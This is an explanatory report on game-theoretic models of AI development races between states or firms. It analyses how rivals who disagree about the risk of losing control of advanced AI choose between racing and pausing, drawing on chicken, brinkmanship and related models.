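# Game-theoretic models of AI races and deterrence when rivals disagree about catastrophe risk

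## The AI race as a game between rivals with different fears

In an AI race, rival states or companies each try to build very capable AI first, and going faster means taking less care. Researchers have studied such races since at least 2013 using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In most published models, both rivals have the same estimate of the danger. In reality, one government may think advanced AI is quite likely to escape anyone's control while the other thinks this is very unlikely, and each may know the other's view.

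Side A is the more fearful power and side B the less fearful one. Each can either race, which means developing at full speed with less safety, or pause, which means holding back. A catastrophe is a loss of control over advanced AI that ruins both sides, whoever built the system. A side's subjective risk is the probability it assigns to catastrophe, and A's may differ from B's.

### Payoffs and equilibrium

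A game theorist describes a situation like this by listing the players, the choices open to each, and each player's payoff from every outcome, which is a number for how good that outcome is for that player. A player's best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff, given what the other player does. A choice that is the best response to everything the other player might do is a dominant strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by switching alone. A game can have more than one equilibrium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't determine which one they should choose.

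For the AI race, take these payoffs, the same for each side:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Winning the race safely | 10 |
| Both sides pause | 0 |
| Losing the race safely | −10 |
| Catastrophe | −100 |

A side that races alone wins unless catastrophe occurs. If both race, they are equally likely to win. The numbers are made up, and only their proportions matter. The most important is the stakes ratio, here 10, which is how bad catastrophe is divided by how good winning is.

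Some race models treat defeat by a rival state as exactly as bad as catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses such a model but acknowledges that the assumption is probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AIs. The two outcomes need separate payoffs here, because a state deciding whether to race is often trading a chance of one against a chance of the other.

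A single probability of catastrophe isn't enough either, since the danger may depend on who is racing. So each side has three. Its own risk is the probability it assigns to catastrophe if it alone races, its rival risk is the probability if only the other side races, and its joint risk is the probability if both do. Joint risk minus rival risk is the added risk: how much danger a side thinks it adds by racing against a rival who is racing already. Weighting the outcomes by these probabilities gives a side's expected payoffs (this report's own working, like all the arithmetic from this table that follows):

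| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Side pauses** | 0 | −10 × (1 − rival risk) − 100 × rival risk |
| **Side races** | 10 × (1 − own risk) − 100 × own risk | −100 × joint risk |

The bottom right entry is short because the equal chances of +10 and −10 cancel.

### Whether to race alone

Suppose the rival is going to pause. Write W for the value of winning and |D| for the size of the loss in a catastrophe. Racing alone is worth (1 − own risk) × W − own risk × |D|, and pausing is worth zero. So a side prefers the mutual pause when

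own risk > W / (W + |D|)

With the payoffs above that is 10/110, or 9.1%.

The condition comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by the user ikaxas on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI risk. The post was a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who had written that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". By the formula, the threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The threshold reaches 50% only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

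One commenter thought this less absurd than it sounds, because somebody in power who expects AI to cure ageing is weighing something close to living forever against dying anyway, and may therefore value winning very highly. ikaxas answered that most government decision-makers aren't thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI labs very well might be. The threshold is therefore only as certain as the stakes ratio, and nobody can look up a government's stakes ratio. The payoff for losing doesn't affect the threshold, because a side comparing racing unopposed with a mutual pause can't lose to a rival in either case.

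### Whether to join a race

Now suppose the rival races regardless. A side that pauses loses, unless catastrophe gets there first, and expects −(1 − rival risk) × W − rival risk × |D|. If it races too, it expects −joint risk × |D|. Pausing comes out ahead when

added risk × |D| > (1 − rival risk) × W

The left-hand term is the danger a side would add by joining the race. The right-hand term is what it would lose by accepting certain defeat instead of an even contest, discounted by the chance that the rival's AI ruins everyone and makes the contest irrelevant. If that chance is 20%, joining must add more than 8 percentage points of danger before staying out is better. If it is 60%, the threshold falls to 4 points, because the contest is less likely to matter.

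A high level of fear doesn't by itself determine whether a side races. A side could put the rival risk at 50% and still race if it thinks its own entry wouldn't change the danger. ikaxas assumes that only the first AI to arrive matters and that it is equally dangerous whoever builds it, so own, rival and joint risk are equal and added risk is zero. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model of when to deploy: a loss from catastrophe that all players bear equally appears in every payoff, and so cancels out of the equilibrium condition. The same reasoning helps make sense of a forecast in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seems unacceptable. They may do so without being reckless if they believe the risk exists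 whether or not they take part.

That belief can be wrong. In the comments, ikaxas granted that the picture changes if the loser's misaligned AI can also cause catastrophe. In the simplest version, each racing side's AI has an independent probability p of causing catastrophe, whether that side wins or loses. If both sides race, the joint risk is 2p − p², so joining a rival's race adds p(1 − p), and a side does better to stay out once p exceeds 10%. Whether a frightened state should join a race therefore depends heavily on whether the loser's AI can also cause catastrophe.

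### Four games from one table

A side may be willing only to race alone, only to join a race, to do either, or to do neither. In each row below, both sides hold the same beliefs and a mutual pause is worth 0.

| Own, rival and joint risk | Racing alone | Both race | Pausing while rival races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5%, 5% | 4.5 | −5 | −14.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20%, 20%, 20% | −12 | −20 | −28 | Stag hunt |
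| 5%, 5%, 20% | 4.5 | −20 | −14.5 | Chicken |
| 20%, 20%, 40% | −12 | −40 | −28 | Pausing is dominant |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of each player's payoffs, from best to worst: defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. The 5% row has that order, so racing is dominant and both sides end at −5 when they could have had 0. This is the common picture of the AI race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for the RAND Corporation, starts from it with a one-shot game in which the United States and China sabotage each other even though cooperation would yield the most economic growth.

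In a stag hunt, each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, but both sides prefer mutual pausing. ikaxas concludes that a treaty is feasible in principle once risk passes the threshold, and that verification and assurance are the hard part. How hard they are depends on how far risk is above the threshold. When added risk is zero, a side should pause only if it puts the probability of the rival pausing above (1 − risk) × W / (risk × |D|). This minimum probability is 40% at 20% risk, but 90% at 10% risk, which is barely past the threshold.

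In chicken, the best replies are reversed, so each side does best to race if the other pauses and to pause if the other races. The game has two equilibria, each with one racer, and each side prefers the one in which it races. In the row for chicken, one racer creates 5% danger and two create 20%, far more than two independent 5% dangers would add up to. If the dangers were independent, chicken could not occur with these payoffs at any stakes ratio. A side would stay out of a race the other had joined only if its own risk exceeded W/|D|, but it would race alone only if that risk were below W/(W + |D|), which is a smaller number. Calling the AI race a game of chicken therefore assumes that competition itself makes AI more dangerous, perhaps because each side cuts corners to stay ahead, and that assumption may well be true but needs an argument.

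*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. This is fine as a rule of thumb, but in the table, the same two rivals racing for the same prize can be in any of these games when only their risks change.

Richer models produce much the same sorting. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pausing state can still win sometimes, one state can lead in capability, and the risk from racing is 15%. They too calculate how bad catastrophe must be for a state to pause when its rival pauses, and how bad it must be for a state to pause when its rival races. For evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas put these thresholds at about 1.6 and 8.9, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 and a safe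 loss 0. The payoffs used here put the harm from catastrophe at 4.5 on that scale. This falls between the thresholds, in a region Roussel and colleagues call "Trust", where the game is a stag hunt. They also find a region, "Subversion", in which the leading state pauses and the laggard races because their capabilities differ, even though they share the same view of the danger.

All of these are one-shot games, but a real race takes years. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The further the leading firm gets ahead of safety, the higher the chance at each moment of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing (roughly, keeping the frontier in step with safety) are both equilibria, and at high risk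 only pacing is. This resembles the progression from prisoner's dilemma through stag hunt to a game in which nobody wants to race. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their capabilities from each other for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

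### The original model and its single view of the risk

The formal literature goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that *AI & Society* published in 2016. In its model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins without a disaster, a losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so an enmity of 0.4 makes a rival's win 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

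In equilibrium the teams skimp on safety, and more enmity makes them skimp more. The best-known result is that more information can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with maximum enmity and a maximum capability of 1, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance rises to two thirds, because a leader with a rival close behind can see exactly how little safety it can keep without losing its lead.

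The teams never disagree about the danger. They all accept that a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster. A footnote lists refinements that the model leaves out, among them imprecise information about capability, unequal enmity and uncertainty about safety levels. The list does not include teams that assign different odds of disaster to the same project. Thirteen years after that report, Roussel and colleagues still treat the cost of uncontrolled AI as an objective quantity, and name differing beliefs about it as a subject for future work.

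### Equilibrium when the rivals disagree

Players in a Nash equilibrium need not hold the same beliefs about the world. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) examines what players must know for their expectations about each other to form an equilibrium. It defines a player as rational if he maximises his expected payoff given his own beliefs. With two players, it is enough that each knows the payoffs, that the other is rational, and what the other expects him to do. The result assumes a common prior only for three or more players. A common prior means that the players started from the same probabilities and differ only because they have since received different information.

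Extending the race to rivals with different fears is then mostly routine (again this report's own working). The model calculates A's payoffs from A's risk estimates and B's payoffs from B's. A knows B's estimate but thinks it is wrong. A uses it only to predict what B will do, and uses its own estimate to decide how to respond. B treats A's estimate the same way.

Suppose A puts all three risks at 20% and B puts all three at 5%. B is in a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever A does. A is in a stag hunt and would keep to a mutual pause, but it can see that B won't pause. Against a racing B, A expects −20 from racing and −28 from pausing, so both race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers lopsided dilemmas like this, in which one player has a dominant move and the other, knowing this, defects in reply. When the players' beliefs differ, they also disagree about how bad their situation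 is. A expects the race to bring each of them a loss of 20, while B expects a loss of 5, and neither has made a mistake given its own beliefs.

Neither side learns anything from the other's opinion, which may seem strange. Whether rational rivals with the same evidence can keep disagreeing is a dispute about common priors, but economists and political scientists do build such models. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser and a decision-maker who start from openly different beliefs and "agree to disagree". In work closer to the arms race, Smith and Stam (2006) defended their earlier model of two nations bargaining under different beliefs about which of them would win a war. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay had called this an unnecessary departure from the convention of a common prior.

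### What the rivals can disagree about

The probability of catastrophe is the obvious thing to disagree about, but it isn't the only one. B might accept A's 20% and think that losing control of an AI would be a bad year and not the end of everything, costing 20 where A says 100. B's threshold for racing alone then rises from 9.1% to 33%, and racing is dominant for it, just as if it had put the risk at 5%. From its choices alone, nobody could tell which of the two B believes. (A different attitude to gambles can blur the picture further.)

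The rivals may also disagree about who would win. Suppose a side puts the rival risk at 20% and the joint risk at 30%. If it thinks both sides are equally likely to win, it stays out of a race its rival has started, since it expects −28 from pausing and −30 from racing. If it keeps the same risk estimates but gives itself a 70% chance of winning, it expects −27.2 from racing and joins.

Rivals may also disagree about whose AI is safer, which can make the added risk of joining a race negative. Suppose each side puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% if it races alone and 20% if only the other side races. If both race, the risk depends on who wins, and with equal chances of winning it is 12.5%. Each side therefore thinks that joining its rival's race lowers the risk by 7.5 percentage points. Both race, each sincerely believing that it is protecting the world from a less careful rival, and at least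 one of them is wrong about whose AI is safer.

Finally, the rivals can agree on the risk from one racer but disagree about how much a second one adds. Suppose both put the risk at 20% if B races alone. B thinks a second racer would make no difference, while A thinks it would raise the risk to 35% because each side would drop its precautions to keep up. If B is certain to race, A does better to stay out when its own entry would add more than 8 points of risk, and here A thinks it would add 15. A expects −28 if B races alone and −35 if both race.

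## The view that the more fearful side yields

When A thinks a second racer would make the race much more dangerous and B is certain to race, A stays out and B takes the prize unopposed. On one view, the more fearful rival usually yields like this. If the contest is over who backs down, the side less afraid of disaster has the advantage. Strategists worked out the idea for nuclear crises in the late 1950s and the 1960s, using the game of chicken and the theory of brinkmanship.

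### Chicken with unequal fears

The game of chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other. The first to swerve loses, but a crash is worse for both than losing. Political scientists have long used the game to describe confrontations between states, and Glenn Snyder's 1971 article on "prisoner's dilemma" and "chicken" models in international politics is still a standard reference.

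Suppose A puts its own risk and its rival risk at 5% but its joint risk at 30%, because it expects two racers to drop their precautions to keep up with each other. B puts its own risk and its rival risk at 1% and its joint risk at 5%. The game below uses the same payoffs as before (10 for winning, −10 for losing, −100 for catastrophe). This calculation and all later ones that apply these payoffs are this report's own.

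| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −14.5, B: 8.9 |
| **A races** | A: 4.5, B: −10.9 | A: −30, B: −5 |

B does better by racing whatever A does. A would like to race alone, but if B races, A gets −14.5 by pausing and −30 by racing. A can see that B will race, so the only equilibrium is for A to pause while B races.

B benefits greatly from A's fear. B now expects a payoff of 8.9, but if A shared B's estimates, both would race and B would expect −5. A would race only if its estimate of the joint risk fell below 14.5%.

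But a difference in fear isn't enough to produce this result. B races whatever A does only because it puts the joint risk below 10.9%. If B put the joint risk at 20%, it would still be less worried than A but would expect −20 from a joint race and −10.9 from staying out. Both sides would then have chicken payoffs. There would be one equilibrium in which A yields and another in which B does, and we can't predict which from the one-shot game alone. The theory of brinkmanship gives a reason to expect A to yield.

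### Brinkmanship and critical risk

If two states can each destroy the other, neither can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, since it would be destroyed too. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state takes steps that make events more likely to get out of hand. Both states share this risk, and it grows until one side finds it intolerable and backs down.

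According to the political scientist Robert Powell, in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003), this model applies only if there is an outcome that both sides consider worse than giving in, and the steps they take to get their way make that outcome more likely. An AI race can meet both conditions. The steps might include cutting a round of safety testing, or letting AI systems run more of the research with less supervision.

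Powell defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of disaster it would run if it could be sure of prevailing. Write w for the value of prevailing, s for the cost of submitting and d for the cost of disaster. Running a risk r is worth w(1 − r) − dr, and submitting is worth −s. The two are equal when

r = (w + s) / (w + d)

With the payoffs used here, that is 20/110, or 18.2%, which is the side's critical risk. The formula assumes the danger ends once one side yields, but in an AI race the winner still has to build the AI. This doesn't change the critical risk if both sides' AIs are equally dangerous. For example, with a 5% risk from whichever side is left racing, winning is worth 4.5 and yielding −14.5, and the critical risk is still 18.2%.

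Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, also used the phrase "critical risk", but for a different probability. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), it is the probability of an American nuclear strike at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking first and waiting. A low critical risk was dangerous because even a slight suspicion of attack would be enough to make the Soviets strike. Fear leads to attack in this analysis because the Soviets could blunt a deliberate American strike by going first. In brinkmanship, a frightened side yields instead, because the danger is an accident that would ruin everyone, and racing harder makes that accident more likely.

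In this example A and B have the same payoffs and therefore the same critical risk, but they disagree about how fast they are approaching it. Suppose A thinks each escalation step adds a 5% risk of catastrophe, and B thinks it adds 1%. A calculates that three steps carry a total risk of 14.3% and four carry 18.5%, so A will commit to at most three. B calculates that nineteen steps carry 17.4% and twenty carry just over 18.2%, so B will commit to as many as nineteen. A thinks nineteen steps would carry a 62% risk.

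If both sides know this, A shouldn't take a single step. Powell shows that when it is clear which state is more resolute, the less resolute one backs down before the crisis starts, because it would lose anyway and would risk disaster along the way. This is the strongest argument for the view that fear is a handicap, because it applies even when both sides have chicken payoffs, where the one-shot game doesn't predict which side yields.

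Counting steps this way treats the total as something each side chooses in advance. In an actual crisis, a side that has survived three steps no longer faces the risk they carried. A still puts the risk of the next step at 5%, and its loss from giving way is still 10, so it faces the same choice as at the start. Its decision then depends on how likely B is to give way soon. If A plans to take one more step and then quit, the step is worth taking only if B is at least 24% likely to give way in the meantime. B, which thinks the step is less dangerous, needs only a 4.5% chance that A will give way. A therefore still needs a much higher chance that its rival will yield than B does, even though A is not bound to stop at the third step.

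### How much a difference in stakes can offset

Fear of catastrophe is only one influence on resolve, and a side that hates losing will tolerate more risk. If A put the harm from losing at 50 instead of 10, its critical risk would rise to 54.5%, which it would reach after fifteen steps. To outlast B's nineteen steps, A would have to put that harm at about 61, six times B's figure. If a side considers defeat by its rival as bad as catastrophe, its critical risk is 100% and it never yields. Some AI race models make this assumption, which leaves no room for brinkmanship because no outcome is worse than giving in.

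B might also be less fearful because it thinks catastrophe would be less bad. If it puts the loss at 20 instead of 100, its critical risk is 66.7%. Powell studied a closely related case, in which the United States builds missile defences that make a nuclear attack less likely to get through. The defences make a hostile smaller state more likely to back down, as the view predicts. But unless they are extremely effective, they also raise the risk that a nuclear weapon hits the United States, because the country presses harder in a crisis when it feels better protected.

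### When neither side knows the other's limit

In Powell's theory, crises happen only when it is unclear which side is more resolute. Each side pushes on in the hope that the other will quit, and each learns from the other's persistence that its rival is more resolute than it seemed. Powell compares this to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run only the risk that the lower bidder accepted, because the risk stops rising when the less resolute side drops out.

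In this model, a state bids more if it is more resolute and less if it believes its opponent is more resolute. It also does better if its opponent thinks it is resolute, whether or not that's true. The bids are much lower than the critical risks. For example, if each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less, a state whose own resolve is 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5%. A higher bid would make it more likely to win, though not certain to, and would also make catastrophe more likely.

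In Powell's model, states disagree about each other's resolve but agree about how fast the danger grows. Powell cites Barry Nalebuff's result that if crises become riskier more quickly, such states drop out sooner and run the same total risk. The result doesn't carry over when A thinks the risk rises quickly and B thinks it rises slowly. A then reaches any given level of perceived risk in fewer steps than B, and B can use the difference to outlast A.

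An earlier model is less kind to the view that resolve wins. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, treats a crisis as a sequence of moves by two states, each unsure of the other's resolve. There, calling brinkmanship a contest of resolve turns out to be misleading. The most resolute state may not prevail, and a state may even become less likely to prevail, and expect a lower payoff, as its resolve grows. Reducing misperception can also make a crisis less stable. So even if fear does lower A's resolve, it doesn't follow that A must lose, once each side has to guess what the other will tolerate. (The idea of critical risk survives in these models. Powell, in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, gave it a firmer basis using the same kind of sequential game.)

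The main historical example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath 2023) models it as a game of chicken that unfolds over time, with both superpowers as active players. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, quoted by Powell, found that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without anyone deciding to start one, accepted some risk of it, and deliberately manipulated that risk to limit Soviet options. They were reluctant to raise the risk further, and even more reluctant to back down. This is decent evidence that governments engage in brinkmanship, but much weaker evidence about what happens when two governments disagree about how dangerous it is.

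An AI race also differs from the simplest models of brinkmanship. In those models escalation only creates risk, but a country that speeds up its AI programme gets closer to winning as well. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a 2025 article in *International Organization*, similarly argues that in a nuclear crisis, the conventional forces a state deploys affect both its chances in a fight and the risk that the fight turns nuclear. If A holds back for a year, it may lose ground that it can't recover by accepting more risk later. A therefore has a reason to take an early step even if it expects to give way in the end, which the three-against-nineteen comparison leaves out.

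### RAND's case against chicken

This view assumes that an AI race can be a game of chicken, which three RAND researchers doubt. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Accelerating against a baseline rival makes a country more likely to come first, but if either country accelerates, both incur a catastrophe cost. In an appendix, they derive the conditions under which their model would become a game of chicken. The baseline country would have to be more likely to win than the accelerating one, and either coming second would have to be better than coming first or the cost of acceleration would have to be negative. They call these conditions "generally unrealistic for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work).

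They are right within their model, but that is because they assume the catastrophe cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. In the terms used here, added risk is zero, so a country whose rival has accelerated always does better to accelerate too.

Now let the cost be c₁ if one country accelerates and c₂ if both do (again this report's own working). Write g for the expected gain from improving one's odds of coming first. By the symmetry of their model, g is the same for a country accelerating alone as for one joining a rival. Accelerating alone is worthwhile if g is greater than c₁, and joining is not worthwhile if g is less than c₂ − c₁. So the game is chicken when

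c₁ < g < c₂ − c₁

This can happen only if the second racer adds more expected harm than the first, which is never the case when their risks are independent. A's beliefs in the worked example meet this condition, because A thinks the first racer adds 5 percentage points of risk and the second adds 25.

Abraham and colleagues note, as a limitation of their model, that it "would change the game" if two accelerating countries made catastrophe more likely than one does. They also leave to future work the case where countries perceive the same information differently. Their objection to chicken therefore depends on the claim that a second racer adds no danger. That is an odd assumption about a race, since in the original race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with no rival would have no reason to skimp on safety, and competition is what makes AI projects dangerous. Whether a second racer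 adds enough danger to make the game chicken is a factual question, and A and B may well answer it differently. If B believes c₂ equals c₁ and A believes c₂ is much larger, B is in RAND's game and A is in chicken.

### The mixed equilibrium, where fear works backwards

When both sides have chicken payoffs, there is a mixed equilibrium in addition to the two in which one side yields. In the mixed equilibrium, each side races with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between racing and pausing. The prediction about fear is then reversed, and the more fearful side is less likely to yield.

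Keep A's beliefs as they were, and let B put the joint risk at 20% so that it has chicken payoffs as well. Suppose B races with probability y. By racing instead of pausing, A gains 4.5 if B pauses and loses 15.5 if B races. These balance when

4.5 × (1 − y) = 15.5 × y

so y is 22.5%. If A becomes more afraid and puts the joint risk at 50%, its loss from racing into B rises to 35.5, and y falls to 11.25%. A's greater fear has halved how often B races.

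A races with a probability of 49% both before and after it becomes more frightened, because that probability has to leave B indifferent and so depends on B's payoffs. A, the more frightened side, races more than twice as often as B before the change and more than four times as often after it. A also gains from its greater fear by its own estimate. Its expected payoff in this equilibrium rises from −3.3 to −1.6 because B races less often.

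The worse a collision would be for A, the less attractive racing is to A. A will then remain willing to race only if a collision becomes less likely, which from A's point of view requires B to race less. The equilibrium requires this change in B's behavior but doesn't explain why B would make it.

That is one reason many people distrust the prediction. At the equilibrium B is indifferent, so it has no reason to race 11.25% of the time rather than 22.5% or never. The equilibrium is also fragile. If A thinks B is even slightly less likely to race than the formula requires, A strictly prefers to race. If B expects this, it strictly prefers to pause, and the pair ends up in one of the other equilibria. It is also unclear how two governments would reach the mixed equilibrium, or how they would adjust to the new one after A had read some alarming research.

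Game theorists, including Aumann and Brandenburger, often read mixed probabilities as players' expectations about each other rather than as coin tosses. On this reading, 22.5% is how likely A thinks B is to race, and B needn't randomise. It is also A's threshold for backing down. A races if it thinks B is less likely than that to race, and pauses if it thinks B is more likely. When A's joint risk rises to 50%, the threshold falls to 11.25%. Considering A alone, this means a smaller suspicion that B will race is enough to make A back down, which supports the view that fear is a weakness. The reversal appears only if we also assume that A's expectation about B falls to match the new threshold, and there is no obvious reason why it should. If anything, A's alarm might encourage B to race.

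In repeated brinkmanship, too, the less fearful side can be the one that yields more often. If both sides keep wavering, each has to yield just often enough to make one more step worthwhile for the other. A needs about a 24% chance that B will yield, and B needs about a 4.5% chance that A will, so B has to yield about five times as often. Powell's 1988 results also include cases where more resolve is a disadvantage, so such reversals can't be dismissed as a quirk of one small table. Still, the mixed equilibrium is a much less persuasive forecast of how a bolder government would react to a frightened one than the equilibrium in which the frightened one yields.

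### Pretending not to be afraid

If A benefits from seeming resolute, it has a reason to hide its fear. Doing so is useless in the first example, where B puts the joint risk at 5%, because B races even if it is certain that A will race too. It could work if B puts the joint risk at 20%, since B then pauses if it thinks A is more than about 49% likely to race. By passing for fearless, A could then raise its expected payoff from −14.5 to 4.5. But B knows that A has this incentive, so it has good reason to ignore calm statements that require no sacrifice from A.

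*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture first given in 1959, examines how to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up forfeits that it loses by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. An AI power could bind itself with long-term contracts for data centres, stake its leaders' reputations on never slowing down, or put someone less frightened in charge. These moves are more convincing than words, but also more dangerous, because A may be unable to stop if B doesn't yield.

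The idea of appearing irrational is called the madman theory. According to Fortune (2026), observers first used it to explain leaders' apparently irrational behaviour, and some leaders later adopted it as a strategy. Richard Nixon reportedly used the term as incoming president to describe how he would force North Vietnam to surrender. Historians see such episodes as evidence that the theory has limited application.

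The political scientist Roseanne McManus tested the theory on many cases in *Crazy like a Fox*, using news reports to identify which leaders had a reputation for madness. The reputation harmed general deterrence, meaning a leader's ability to avoid being challenged in the first place, and had mixed effects on bargaining during crises. A follow-up paper by McManus, quoted in a commentary on Tufts University's website, found that a slight reputation for madness may help in a crisis. In a talk also titled *Crazy Like a Fox*, McManus suggested that seeming mad makes threats more credible but promises of peace less credible, so an adversary has less to gain by conceding.

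This evidence bears on AI only indirectly, because a leader who says that advanced AI is perfectly safe doesn't look mad and may sound like much of the industry. But the problem with promises still applies. Suppose A puts all three risks at 20%, and so would keep to a mutual pause, but persuades B that it puts them at 5%. B will then expect A to race whatever happens, even during an agreed pause. Even if B would prefer to pause if A did, it has no reason to believe that A will.

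## The view that the less fearful side sets the pace for both

A, the more fearful side, yields to a racing B only if it thinks that joining the race would add a lot of danger. On a second view, joining usually would not, because most of the risk is already there once B races. A can then mainly change its own chance of winning, so it races about as recklessly as B despite its greater fear.

### Why a careful player copies a reckless one

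Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models N players who each decide how loosely to restrict a risky technology, where xᵢ is player i's looseness. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown critical level they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The probability of catastrophe, F(x), depends only on the looseness x chosen by the loosest player.

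If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and player i wins with probability xᵢ^α / Σxⱼ^α. The exponent α measures how much looseness helps. When α is close to zero, everyone has nearly the same chance, and when it is very large, the loosest player almost always wins. Losing is worth 0, catastrophe is worth −1, and winning is worth wᵢ, which can differ between players. If m is the highest looseness that anyone chooses, player i's expected payoff is

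Uᵢ = [1 − F(m)] × (xᵢ^α / Σxⱼ^α) × wᵢ − F(m)

A player that is stricter about safety than another can improve its chance of winning by loosening a little, and this adds no danger because the other player is already looser. It therefore keeps loosening until it catches up. In any equilibrium where no player randomises, all players are equally loose, however much each wants to win.

A player who saw no value in winning would have no reason to catch up. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of an atomic bomb ending human life. Polborn interprets this as a w of zero. Compton later settled on accepting a risk of up to about three in a million, so even he was willing to take some risk to win.

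Nobody gains by being stricter than the rest, so a shared level x is an equilibrium if nobody wants to be looser. The player who values winning most is the most tempted. If w is that player's valuation, x is an equilibrium when, for every y above x,

[1 − F(x)] × w/N − F(x) ≥ [1 − F(y)] × y^α / ((N − 1)x^α + y^α) × w − F(y)

The left side is the player's payoff from staying at x, and the right side is its payoff from moving alone to y, both calculated using only that player's own valuation.

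In Polborn's numerical example, F rises linearly and winning is worth a tenth as much to each player as avoiding catastrophe. With two players, the safest equilibrium carries a 6.7% risk of catastrophe when α is 3 and a 42% risk when α is 30, even though the players fear catastrophe just as much in the second case. With α at 3, the risk stays at 6.7% if only one player values winning at a hundredth as much as avoiding catastrophe, but falls to 0.7% if both do. Dropping all restrictions is also always an equilibrium, because a player who kept its own while the others dropped theirs would only lower its chance of winning.

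Polborn also finds that two competitors can be worse than many, provided nobody values winning more than they dread catastrophe. With more rivals, a small loosening is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad for the player who causes it. With ten players, the risk in the safest equilibrium falls from 6.7% to 3.4%, or from 42% to 34% with the higher α. (The figures for ten players are this report's own working. Polborn's formula gives 2.6% and 21%, but it checks only that a small loosening doesn't pay, and from those levels a large one would.)

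Economists have met a similar problem in geoengineering. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, points out that blocking some sunlight with particles in the stratosphere is so cheap that one country could do it for the whole planet. The country that most wants to cool the Earth could then impose its choice on all the others. In Polborn's model, the other players live with the results of the most eager player's choice and also copy it.

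### When the players disagree about the danger

Polborn's players want to win to different degrees, but they all accept the same F. Suppose instead that each player has its own estimate, Fᵢ (this report's own working). For a player who is stricter than the loosest one, the benefit of loosening a little is

[1 − Fᵢ(m)] × wᵢ × (increase in its chance of winning)

This benefit is positive unless the player is certain of catastrophe or indifferent to winning. Fear makes it smaller, because the contest is less likely to matter, but can't make it negative. So the matching result still holds, and A loosens until it reaches B's level.

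The player who would stop last, given its own estimate of the risk, now sets the pace. That isn't necessarily the player who most wants to win, because B could want to win less than A and still go further if it thinks loosening is safe.

In one version of the two-player example, α is 3 and A thinks any given level of looseness is four times as dangerous as B does. Two players like A would stop loosening when they put the risk at 6.7%. B also stops when it puts the risk at 6.7%, but by then A puts it at 26.7%. A matches B anyway, because full restraint would leave the danger unchanged and give B a certain win. A's payoff is −0.23 if it matches B and −0.27 if it chooses full restraint.

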